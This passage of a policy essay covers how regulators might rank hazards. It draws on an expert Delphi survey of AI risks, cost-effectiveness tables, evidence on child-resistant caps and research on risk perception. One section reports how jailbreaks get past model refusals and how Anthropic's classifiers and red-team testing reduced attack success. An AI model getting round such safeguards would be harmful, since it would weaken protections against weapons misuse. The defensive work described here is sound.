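Each risk had its own group of raters. For example, 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities but only 34 in environmental harm. The ranking therefore compares groups of people as well as risks. Specialists may have chosen their field because it worries them, and some fields may attract more worried people than others.

The panel was not a random sample. The researchers invited 826 people by email or through referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants joined through a public sign-up form or professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend three rounds answering questions about its risks. This would not change the ranking if it raised every estimate by the same proportion, but nobody knows whether it did.

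The percentages are averages of the experts' estimates, and no one can yet check most of them against actual events. Cybercrime has a history of losses, but misalignment and dangerous capabilities have little comparable history, and the experts disagreed more about them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a field often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy.

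Some of the categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the two most likely catastrophes may partly be the same one. Because of this overlap, and because the risks are probably correlated, it would be a mistake to combine their probabilities as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but the study didn't estimate this combined chance.

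Competitive dynamics is an awkward item for a different reason. Peter Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A regulator can't prosecute a company for being in a race, so it can only enforce specific duties that the company might neglect under competitive pressure, such as testing a model before release.

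The bottom of the list also needs careful interpretation, because the severity scale covered harm to people, property and the environment but not to AI systems themselves. Experts struggled to rate the risk to AI welfare, and the researchers warn against reading its low score as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

### Does mitigation change the order?

As EPA's Science Advisory Board pointed out, the largest risk is not always the one that a regulator can reduce most. The Delphi study asked experts for each risk's probability under business as usual and with mitigation. For seven risks, the table shows the difference between the two, which is how much the experts expected mitigation to lower the probability. The figures for false information with mitigation and for environmental harm under business as usual are from PPC Land.

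| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigation | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 |

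The order does change. Competitive dynamics moves from sixth to joint first, environmental harm drops from joint fourth to last, and power centralization falls from third to fifth. Dangerous capabilities stay near the top on both measures, as do weapons and cyberattacks, so a regulator could reasonably start with these whether it cared more about the size of a risk or about how much that risk could be reduced.

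A large risk has more room to fall than a small one, which may explain part of the pattern. Taking each reduction as a share of the original risk corrects for this. Mitigation removes about 58 percent of the risk from competitive dynamics, 47 percent from misalignment, 44 percent from dangerous capabilities and 29 percent from environmental harm. Different starting levels therefore don't fully explain the contrast between competitive dynamics and environmental harm. But the difference between misalignment and dangerous capabilities is small, and the original estimates have wide intervals.

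The more serious difficulty is that the reductions come from everything that governments and companies might do together. The experts did not say how much of each reduction would come from enforcement, or what enforcement would cost, so the study's figures can't show how much inspections would achieve. If developers are already taking all the measures that would reduce the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points, and would continue without being watched, inspecting them would achieve very little. If they would drop those measures once nobody was checking, inspections might be worth the whole 9 points.

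Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess how tractable the risks are, and they suggest a separate Delphi study of possible mitigations. That study would be most useful to a regulator if experts considered one measure at a time, such as outside testing of whether models can help with biological weapons, and estimated how much harm it would prevent with and without inspections.

### Do other rankings agree?

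The same experts also all saw the full list of risks and each picked up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer share a basic view of the facts, tied for fourth at 21.6 percent. Competitive dynamics, which had tied for first on severity, was not in the top five. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity.

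This second ranking avoids the problem of having different raters for different risks, but it lets people judge risks outside their expertise. Each expert also decides what makes a risk worrying. Someone might choose overreliance because it affects many people, even if they don't expect it to kill a million of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The survey asked for the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical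 infrastructure, followed by AI-assisted military systems, and then by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

Cyberattacks ranked near the top in both surveys. The forecasters were more worried about ordinary errors in infrastructure. The closest Delphi category, AI that lacks capability or robustness, was not among the five most severe. Power centralization could hardly appear in the forecasters' answers, because their question counted only deaths and damage.

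The two studies differ more in their probabilities than in their rankings. The forecasters saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance by that date of very roughly 16 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave 21.5 percent to dangerous capabilities alone over a similar period, so the chance of a catastrophe from any of the 24 risks must be at least that high. The Delphi figure is higher even though the study's death threshold was a million, compared with 50 in the forecasters' question. Part of the gap may come from gradual losses and harm to democracy, which only the Delphi study counted. Even so, a regulator should be wary of treating 10 percent as a firm cutoff.

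In surveys, the public gives more weight than experts to everyday harms. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that Australians worried most about jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The campaign wants stronger rules, but its finding on misuse fits the expert rankings. Unemployment is also among the five risks that the Delphi panel thought would stay above 10 percent despite mitigation. The clearest difference is privacy, which is not among the panel's five most severe risks or its five most common concerns.

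A survey can also measure how much risk people would accept, rather than which risk they would tackle first. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026), who also helped lead the Delphi study, reports that 80 percent of 933 Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. This suggests strong support for action against catastrophic risks, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between cyberattacks and misalignment.

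Misuse of AI for cyberattacks comes closest to being a common priority. It ranks high by severity and probability of catastrophe, remains high after mitigation, and appears near the top of both expert surveys. Lower down the list, small changes in the question can move a hazard several places, so a regulator would need other reasons to prioritize one over another.

### Choosing companies instead of hazards

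The Delphi study may be more useful for deciding whom to inspect. Experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They judged AI users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but at most moderately responsible. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated companies that supply data and computing power among the least vulnerable and assigned them comparatively little responsibility.

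The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. A company that slows down for safety bears the burden of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The experts also rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries. A regulator might use these ratings to decide where to look for harm, even if the company best placed to prevent it is a developer in another industry.

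Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce several risks at once. An inspector can check whether a developer's safeguards work without knowing which of those risks is largest. This is a good reason to start with the developers of the most capable models, and most doubts about the ranking don't weaken it. It applies less to power centralization and unemployment, because safeguards in a model would do little to prevent them. Those risks may be better left to competition and labour authorities.

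## Should cheap fixes come before the worst hazards?

A safeguard that reduces several risks at once appeals to a regulator with few staff because it prevents a lot of harm for the effort. An agency could apply the same test to everything it does, ranking its possible actions by cost-effectiveness (the harm each prevents per unit of money or staff time) instead of ranking hazards by size. EPA's Science Advisory Board advised looking for the greatest risk reductions, and this approach also considers the cost of each. The agency would immediately assign staff to a modest hazard that takes little money or staff time to reduce, and would assign none to a huge hazard that nobody knows how to reduce.

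The legal scholar Cary Coglianese compares this rule with alternatives in *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?*, published in The Regulatory Review. He imagines a regulator that knows all the figures for certain but can take only one of four actions, each of which would remove all the expected harm from one hazard.

| Option | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm removed | Cost | Net benefit |
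|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $100 | $10 | $55 | -$45 |
| B | 30% | $80 | $24 | $40 | -$16 |
| C | 50% | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 70% | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator that targets the biggest hazard chooses A, one that targets the biggest risk chooses C, and one that wants the largest net benefit chooses D. Other rules leave more than one option. Ruling out costs above $35 as excessive leaves C and D, as does refusing to do more harm than good. If any risk above $20 is unacceptable, the regulator could act on B, C or D. The figures don't determine which rule to apply, so Coglianese wants regulators to pick one and be open about it.

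Option D also has the best ratio, at $2.80 of harm removed per dollar, compared with $1.20 for C. Coglianese writes that when a regulator can take several actions, the most efficient mix is the one with the largest total net benefit. That mix may include small hazards that are cheap to manage and leave out large ones that are very unlikely or very expensive to control. A chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission once recommended a portfolio balanced between low-, medium- and high-risk activities. Coglianese would instead judge each action by its return, and sees no value in a balance of risks for its own sake.

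### Four hazards and $10 million

Most agencies run out of money before they run out of worthwhile things to do. Imagine a product safety agency with $10 million to spend and four hazards to consider:

| Hazard | Injuries a year | Cost of the fix | Share removed | Injuries prevented | Prevented per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders | 1,000 | $8 million | 40% | 400 | 50 |
| Heaters | 600 | $5 million | 50% | 300 | 60 |
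| Extension cords | 400 | $5 million | 70% | 280 | 56 |
| Toys | 100 | $1 million | 90% | 90 | 90 |

Ranking the hazards by size puts ladders first, followed by heaters, extension cords and toys. Ranking them by ratio swaps ladders and toys, so the worst hazard comes last.

If the agency can pay for part of a fix and get a proportional part of the result, it prevents the most injuries by funding fixes in order of injuries prevented per dollar. Any dollar moved to a fix with a lower ratio would prevent fewer injuries. Following this order, the agency pays for the toy and heater programs, spends its last $4 million on four-fifths of the extension cord program, and prevents 614 injuries. Starting with ladders and spending the remaining $2 million on heaters would prevent 520.

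Many fixes are all or nothing, however. An agency can't issue four-fifths of a safety standard. If each program needs its full budget, the results look quite different:

| How the agency chooses | What it funds | Cost | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst hazard first | Ladders, then toys | $9 million | 490 |
| Best ratio first | Toys, then heaters | $6 million | 390 |
| Best combination | Heaters and extension cords | $10 million | 580 |

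Ranking by ratio does worst here. Spending $1 million on toys leaves the agency $1 million short of paying for both the heater and extension cord programs, so $4 million goes unspent. The best combination leaves out the toy fix, even though it has the best ratio. This problem shrinks when each fix takes up only a small part of the budget, because little money is then left over.

Overlap between fixes causes a separate error. When a heater overloads an extension cord and hurts someone, either fix would prevent the injury, so the table counts it twice. If there are 140 such injuries, the heater and extension cord programs together prevent 440 injuries. The ladder and toy programs prevent 490, so they are the better choice. Cox found the same fault in hazard scores, and the remedy is again to compare whole combinations.

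A cheap fix also need not be a cost-effective one. The health policy researcher Tammy Tengs showed this with real programs in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, or NCPA, a US think tank. Tengs took ten health and safety measures on which the country was spending about $210 million a year, and worked out how many years of life the same money would save under different rules:

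| Rule for spending the money | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Largest total saving first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest first | 8,367 |
| Most people affected first | 8,999 |
| Most cost-effective first | 9,325 |

"Cheapest first" did almost as badly as "largest saving first". A ban on asbestos in car transmission parts, second on the list of cheap measures, cost $22,112 a year but saved only 0.000333 of a life-year, or about $66 million per life-year. Tengs let leftover money pay for some of the patients who needed heart transplants, so these programs met the condition under which the ratio order always wins. Even so, the ratio order beat "most people affected first" by less than 4 percent.

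### The missing 60,000 lives

The case that governments waste lives by ignoring cost-effectiveness rests largely on two sets of figures. John Morrall, an economist in the White House budget office, produced the first in the 1980s, a table of the cost per death averted of 44 federal regulations. The costs ranged from $100,000 to $72 billion, and a third were above $100 million. Sunstein and many other scholars reproduced the table or relied on it. If the figures were right, moving money from the costliest regulations per death averted to the least costly would save many more lives.

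The second set came from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. John Graham, the center's director, called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". He and Tengs took the 185 measures with national figures, which cost $21.4 billion a year, and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them would save 60,200 more lives a year.

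The law professor Lisa Heinzerling reexamined the data behind both. Her *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998) found that many of the costliest rules in Morrall's table had never taken effect, often because the agencies had decided that the benefits were too small. Morrall had also replaced some agencies' risk estimates with lower ones and discounted future lives by 10 percent a year, so a death prevented decades from now counted for very little. He estimated that a limit on arsenic in workplaces would save 11.7 lives a year, but discounting cut this to about 0.35, which made the rule look more than thirty times as expensive per life. Without Morrall's adjustments, all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. Economists at the time commonly valued a life at $3 million to $7 million.

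The estimate of 60,000 lives has similar problems. Heinzerling (2002) reports in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that EPA had never put 79 of those into effect. Tengs told a Senate committee that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 measures. So for at least 59 environmental measures, the study seems to have reallocated money that nobody was spending. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some controls voluntarily, and that experts had said so. Heinzerling thought this implausible for such supposedly expensive controls. The study also listed some measures more than once with different cost estimates, including one for phosphorus plants that appeared five times.

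Tengs and Graham also discounted future years of life, at 5 percent a year. If a measure saves a 35-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 77, the last of those 42 years counts as about an eighth of a year. Tengs defended this with a well-known paradox. If future lives count in full and money in the bank earns interest, it is always better to wait and save more people later, so nobody ever gets saved. Heinzerling answered that the cost of saving lives may rise too, and that some exposures can only be prevented now. Donohue defended discounting in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*. Whether to discount greatly affects the order of priorities, because discounting lowers the rank of every measure against cancer and other slow diseases.

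Heinzerling's criticism damages the number much more than the principle. She acknowledged that her own corrected figures for Morrall's rules also depended on value judgments. The lesson for a regulator is that most of the promised gain lay outside regulation. More than half of the extra lives came from medicine, and less than 2 percent, or at most about 1,200 lives, would have come from EPA shifting effort among its own measures. In a separate calculation from the same data, Tengs found that the money spent on 139 government regulations could save 211,000 life-years instead of 94,000. That gain is less than a fifth of the roughly 638,000 life-years that the full reallocation promised. The NCPA report describes a ban on asbestos in brake parts as current practice, six years after a court had struck it down.

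The worst hazards may also have the cheapest fixes more often than the tables suggest. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst John Mendeloff listed estimates by Morrall and Ivy Broder for five workplace standards. The arsenic standard cost $20.2 million per cancer death averted and the benzene standard $18.9 million. The asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 per death averted, and it accounted for almost 90 percent of the deaths the five were expected to prevent. An agency would have started with asbestos whether it put the worst hazard or the cheapest fix first. This fits Morgenstern's hunch that early spending on a large, neglected risk achieves the most.

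### Who decides the order, and whose money counts?

Driesen (2001) objected in *Getting Our Priorities Straight* that critics who called regulators' priorities irrational had hardly looked at the laws that set them. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate large sources of hazardous air pollutants before small ones, and the Superfund law requires waste sites to be ranked by relative risk. Congress also chooses which problems go on the list. EPA had regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants in about two decades, so in 1990 Congress named 189 itself. Congress barred lawsuits over the order of some of these schedules, because such disputes can delay all the regulations without protecting anyone.

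Driesen also argued that a table of costs per life saved is little help in deciding which hazards to regulate first. A rule that costs $50 million per life saved may be too strict, but the agency may still have been right to take up that hazard when it did.

Besides, most of the costs in such tables fall on companies. A rule that costs carmakers $1 billion may take no more of an agency's staff time than one that costs them $10 million, and an agency short of staff needs to know how much harm each rule would prevent per member of staff. When a rule is dropped, the money a factory saves goes to its owners or customers rather than to vaccinations. Driesen complained that reformers who wrote about misallocated "social resources" never made clear whether they meant the government's or the companies'.

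These are good reasons not to read priorities straight off a table, but cost still matters. Congress may have chosen a poor order, and it would choose better if it knew what each option achieves. The law also leaves managers some discretion, such as how many people to assign to each rule. Harm prevented per member of staff is a sensible guide to those decisions, provided that somebody can estimate it without much work. The estimate itself can be a burden. The US law on toxic chemicals required EPA to weigh costs against benefits, and Driesen reports that industry responded by resisting requests for data on health effects. EPA regulated only a handful of substances under that law.

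Strictness does affect priorities in one way, which Mendeloff had described twenty years earlier. Companies fight very strict rules harder, so these rules take longer to write and defend, and an agency that insists on them gets to fewer hazards. Suppose each of five chemicals kills 100 workers a year, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. One standard that cuts exposure to a single chemical by 95 percent would save about 95 workers a year, while five standards that each cut exposure to a different chemical by 50 percent would save 250. Mendeloff thought the five standards would very likely be more cost-effective, since the last part of a reduction is usually the most expensive.

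The acrylonitrile standard, for example, lowered the limit for this industrial chemical from 20 parts per million to 2, at an average cost of $3.5 million per death averted. Mendeloff reckoned that the final step, from 3 to 2, probably cost at least twice as much per death averted. Someone who thinks society should pay at most $3.5 million would therefore want a looser limit. But Mendeloff admitted there was only weak evidence that strictness had caused agencies to neglect other hazards. The gain also depends on the agency using the time it saves to write the other four standards.

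### Did child-resistant caps work?

Every ratio depends on an estimate of how much harm the fix removes, which can be hard to establish. Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles are the standard example of a cheap and successful fix. The United States required them on aspirin in 1972 and on prescription drugs in 1974.

Clarke and Walton, in *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* (1979), used poison control and national health data to compare aspirin poisonings among children under five before the safety packaging requirement and two to three years after it. They credited the caps with a reduction of 45 to 55 percent for baby aspirin and 40 to 45 percent for other aspirin products. But poisonings may have been falling already, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate that decline from the effect of the caps. If poisonings had been falling by 10 percent a year,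 they would have dropped by 27 percent in three years without any caps.

The economist Kip Viscusi looked instead for a break in the trend. *The Lulling Effect* (Viscusi, 1984) found no significant effect of the caps on aspirin poisonings, but an "alarming" upward shift in the trend for poisonings from other painkillers. Viscusi argued that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, and some put bottles within reach because they thought children could not open them. He argued that this carelessness then spread to medicines without such caps. His *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) again reported no downward shift in poisonings from products with caps, and an increase in poisonings from related products without them.

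Figures that the CDC, the US public health agency, published in the early 1980s fit this less well. Young children's emergency room visits fell from about 48,000 to 34,000 for products that had to have safety packaging, and rose from 51,000 to 56,000 for other products. Most of that rise came from growth in the number of children, as the rate rose only from 3.2 to 3.3 visits per 1,000 children. A large lulling effect on other products should have raised the rate more, although the total could hide a small effect or one confined to painkillers.

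The strongest evidence for the caps is their estimated effect on deaths. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that the caps had cut the number of young children killed each year by prescription drugs by 45 percent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), that came to about 460 lives saved since 1974, or roughly 20 a year. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many children would have died without the caps, and his agency had an interest in the answer.

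Rodgers and Viscusi may both be right, since they studied different drugs and different outcomes. A medical review, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, describes the caps as a way to delay children until an adult steps in. A child who needs longer to open a bottle may swallow fewer pills, which still counts as a poisoning but is less likely to be fatal. The review also reports that more than half of poisonings involve medicines in packaging that meets the standard. If nearly all medicines come in such packaging, we would expect this even if the caps prevent many poisonings.

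On balance, the caps probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than the early studies implied. An agency working out a ratio should also count the effects on neighbouring products. If caps prevent 50 poisonings from the bottles that have them, but carelessness adds 10 from bottles that don't, the fix prevents 40 poisonings overall.

### When a technical fix is a good bet

A regulator usually has to choose before it has twenty years of mortality data. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy, proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for judging in advance whether a technical fix is likely to work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes the rules using vaccines, which meet all three, and reading instruction, which does not.

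First, the effect should depend mostly on the technology itself. A vaccine protects the patient even in a badly run health system, whereas the success of a reading method depends on the teacher, the school and the child. Second, people should be able to judge the results by criteria that few would dispute. Third, research should be improving a standard technical core that already exists. Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes* that the best way to teach reading varies so much with context that researchers have never reached a consensus.

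Child-resistant caps do well on the second and third rules, because anyone can count poisonings and manufacturers can improve a standard closure. They only half meet the first rule, because a cap works only if somebody screws it back on. That step in the causal chain depends on parents, who in Viscusi's account were lulled into taking less care.

A hazard with many possible controls also deserves some priority, even if no single control has an especially good ratio, because the regulator may need only one of them to work. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* sorts measures against injuries, including poisonings, by whether they work before, during or after the harmful event. For medicines, a regulator could limit the number of pills in a bottle, require a cap that slows a child down, and fund a poison hotline for parents. If three measures each have a 50 percent chance of working, and their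 failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 88 percent. A regulator might prefer to tackle that hazard over one with a single remedy that has a 70 percent chance of working. The advantage shrinks if the measures would all fail for the same reason, such as careless parents.

An agency with more options can also stop at a sensible point. An intermediate limit for acrylonitrile, for example, would have provided much of the benefit without the final, most expensive step.

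### What a safeguard for AI costs

Few safeguards for frontier AI have published figures for both cost and effect. Classifiers are the best documented. These programs check conversations with a model and block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are needed because users find "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get past a model's training to refuse. Results published by the developer Anthropic for several designs show how quickly the ratio of effect to cost can change.

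Anthropic described the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. In a test, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. But the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and added 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that the model refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company then tried a classifier that reads the user's request and the model's answer together. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but increased computation by 50 percent.

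The next design had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any that Anthropic had tested, and it removed most of the added computing cost. A check that needs very little computing, because it reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The design adds about 1 percent to computing costs. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that no attack got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the test.

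The cost thus fell more than twentyfold in about a year. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would pay $237 million a year for the first version and $10 million for the later one. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US agencies use, the first version would have to prevent 24 expected deaths a year to justify its cost, and the later one would have to prevent one. A regulator that had ranked AI safeguards by cost in early 2025 would have had to redo the ranking in 2026.

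This calculation shows how much harm a classifier would have to prevent, but nobody has measured how much it does prevent, since a blocked attempt in a test is not the same as a prevented attack. Success rates per attempt can also mislead. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a nearly 90 percent chance of getting through at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but the example shows why Anthropic's testers looked especially for "universal" jailbreaks that work on many questions.

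Classifiers are a reasonable choice by Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. They have a technical core that developers are improving, and people can agree on how to count refusals and successful attacks. The causal link is incomplete, because someone refused by one company's model can turn to a model without a classifier. Most of the gain from requiring classifiers would therefore come from developers that don't yet use them. Classifiers could also lull a developer into releasing a more dangerous model than it otherwise would.

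### What happens to the hard problems?

A weapons classifier has a known price and a test score, but nobody can yet say what it would cost to halve the risk of misalignment, which experts in the Delphi study gave a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. An agency that sets priorities by measured risk reduction per dollar therefore can't rank misalignment. If new cheap fixes keep appearing, the agency may never get to it, even though each of its choices looks sensible at the time.

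The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in 1967 that quick technical fixes at least relieve urgent problems while people work out fuller solutions, as Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* recounts. This defence holds only if people keep working on the fuller solutions, and the philosopher Arne Naess doubted that they would. He thought enthusiasm for such fixes protects existing interests and encourages people to define problems too narrowly, according to a 2018 account in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. A company might well prefer a regulator that spends its time on classifiers to one that asks whether the company should build its next model at all.

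An agency can guard against this by setting aside part of its budget for hazards that have no good fix yet, and judging that spending separately, because research on such hazards would always look worse than bottle caps if both were judged on this year's results. Sarewitz and Nelson thought this research should be presented honestly, as a long-term search for basic knowledge with a significant chance of failure.

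An agency can sometimes work out how much harm it could have prevented with the money it holds in reserve. In the product safety example, leaving aside the overlap between heaters and extension cords, the best use of $10 million prevents 580 injuries a year. If the agency keeps back $1 million for research, its best remaining choice is to work on ladders and toys, which prevents 490. Funding the research therefore means 90 more injuries a year, and the agency should be able to explain why it expects the results to prevent more than that in the end.

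## Should visible harms or hidden ones come first?

To estimate how much harm a fix would prevent, a regulator first has to count that harm, and some harms are much easier to count than others. When a ladder collapses and injures someone, the victim and the hospital know about it, but when a lender's software wrongly rejects people from one neighbourhood, the applicants may assume that their credit was poor. A regulator with few staff has to decide how to divide their time between dealing with visible harms and looking for unreported ones.

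The case for starting with visible harms is partly political. An agency depends on legislators for its budget, and legislators can see a drop in ladder injuries after it acts. If it spends its first years on harms nobody has heard of, it may lose its funding before it has results to show. Court cases over visible harms are also easier to win.

A regulator might put hidden harms first because often nobody else is dealing with them. A rejected borrower who doesn't suspect anything wrong will not sue. People with little power may stay silent even when they know what happened, because complaining is expensive or risky for them. The body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales makes some allowance for this by giving risks to asylum seekers priority over risks to clients who want advice on commercial contracts (Baldwin and Black, 2016, *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*).

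A rough calculation can include both arguments. Suppose a faulty heater injures 1,000 people a year, and lawsuits would prevent 800 of those injuries without the regulator. A chemical in a household paint injures 500 a year, and nobody has noticed. Winning a case against the heater would prevent 200 more injuries, and winning one against the paint would prevent 500. If the agency has a 90 percent chance of winning the heater case and a 40 percent chance of winning the paint case, it can expect to prevent 180 injuries with the first and 200 with the second. The hidden harm comes out slightly ahead, but it would fall behind if the chance of winning the paint case were 30 percent.

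### Why some hazards cause alarm

A hazard can be visible in the sense that everyone worries about it, even if it has hurt hardly anyone. Slovic, who helped score the 93 hazards described earlier, spent years asking lay people what they thought of such hazards, and *Perception of risk* (1987) summarizes these "psychometric" studies. Participants rated each hazard on qualities such as how new it was and whether people could control their exposure. Two factors explained much of the variation in their ratings.

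The first factor was dread. A hazard scored high on it if people felt they had no control over it, or thought it could kill many at once or put the risks on people who got few of the benefits. The second was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, impossible to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Dread mattered most, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

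Experts judged risk differently, and their ratings mostly followed the number of deaths a year. The table shows how members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, and a small group of risk experts ranked some of the same 30 activities and technologies.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1st | 20th |
| Motor vehicles | 2nd | 1st |
| Smoking | 4th | 2nd |
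| Police work | 8th | 17th |
| Surgery | 10th | 5th |
| Swimming | 19th | 10th |
| X-rays | 22nd | 7th |

The two groups nearly agreed about cars and cigarettes. They disagreed most about nuclear power and X-rays. One group saw more risk in nuclear power than the other did, and less in X-rays, although both involve radiation.

Slovic also argued that an accident has "signal value", meaning that people treat it as information about what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a broader theory of why minor events can have such large effects. In this theory, a hazard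 interacts with psychology, institutions and culture in ways that can strengthen or weaken the public's response. Indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, for example, are serious risks that draw a weak response.

Some of this alarm is reasonable. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a new type of plant is safe, with one serious accident per 1,000 plant-years, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, with one per 10 plant-years. Its estimate of the annual risk of a serious accident at a plant is about 1 percent. If the first plant has a serious accident in its first year, the estimate should jump to about 9 percent, even if nobody was hurt. One more train crash would barely change the estimate for railways, because there have been so many train journeys. A regulator of a new technology therefore has good reason to investigate a striking accident promptly,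 but less reason to keep staff on the problem if the investigation finds an isolated fault.

### Are the public's fears values or mistakes?

Slovic thought that the public's ranking deserved respect in its own right. Kunreuther and Slovic argued in *Science, Values, and Risk* (1997) that experts also make value judgments, starting with the choice of what to measure. Between 1950 and 1970, US coal mines became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous by deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second.

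Kunreuther and Slovic also asked whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash, and whether a risk imposed on a child is more serious than one an adult accepts. An expert who simply counts deaths has answered both questions, perhaps without noticing. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues went further in *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that people's fears express their cultural values, including their idea of a good society. On this view, an agency that replaces those fears with expert cost-benefit analysis also overrides the values behind them.

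Sunstein accepted that some of the qualities on Slovic's list should count, but thought Slovic's data showed that many fears come from factual errors. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes an experiment in which Slovic and colleagues told people that car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate deaths from 40 other causes. Participants overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones such as stroke, asthma and diabetes. They also tended to think that homicide killed more people than suicide, although suicide killed more. Sunstein attributes these errors to the "availability heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be likely if they can easily think of an example.

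This reply is strong but incomplete. Someone who wants a regulator to put homicide ahead of suicide because they think it kills more people has made a factual mistake, and respecting their values doesn't correct it. But experts make mistakes too. Sunstein reports that toxicologists who work for industry are much more optimistic about chemicals than those who work for government or universities. Kunreuther and Slovic cite a study that gave people either survival rates or death rates for two lung cancer treatments. The share who preferred radiation to surgery was 44 percent with one wording and 18 percent with the other, and the effect was as strong for doctors as for anyone else.

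An agency can often tell whether a disagreement about priorities is over facts or values by giving people the correct figures and asking again. People who still want priority for a risk they cannot avoid are expressing a value, whereas concern that disappears was based on an error. Errors can also make people worry too little. The public's low concern about radon, which EPA's staff had ranked joint first among cancer risks, looks more like missing information than a considered preference.

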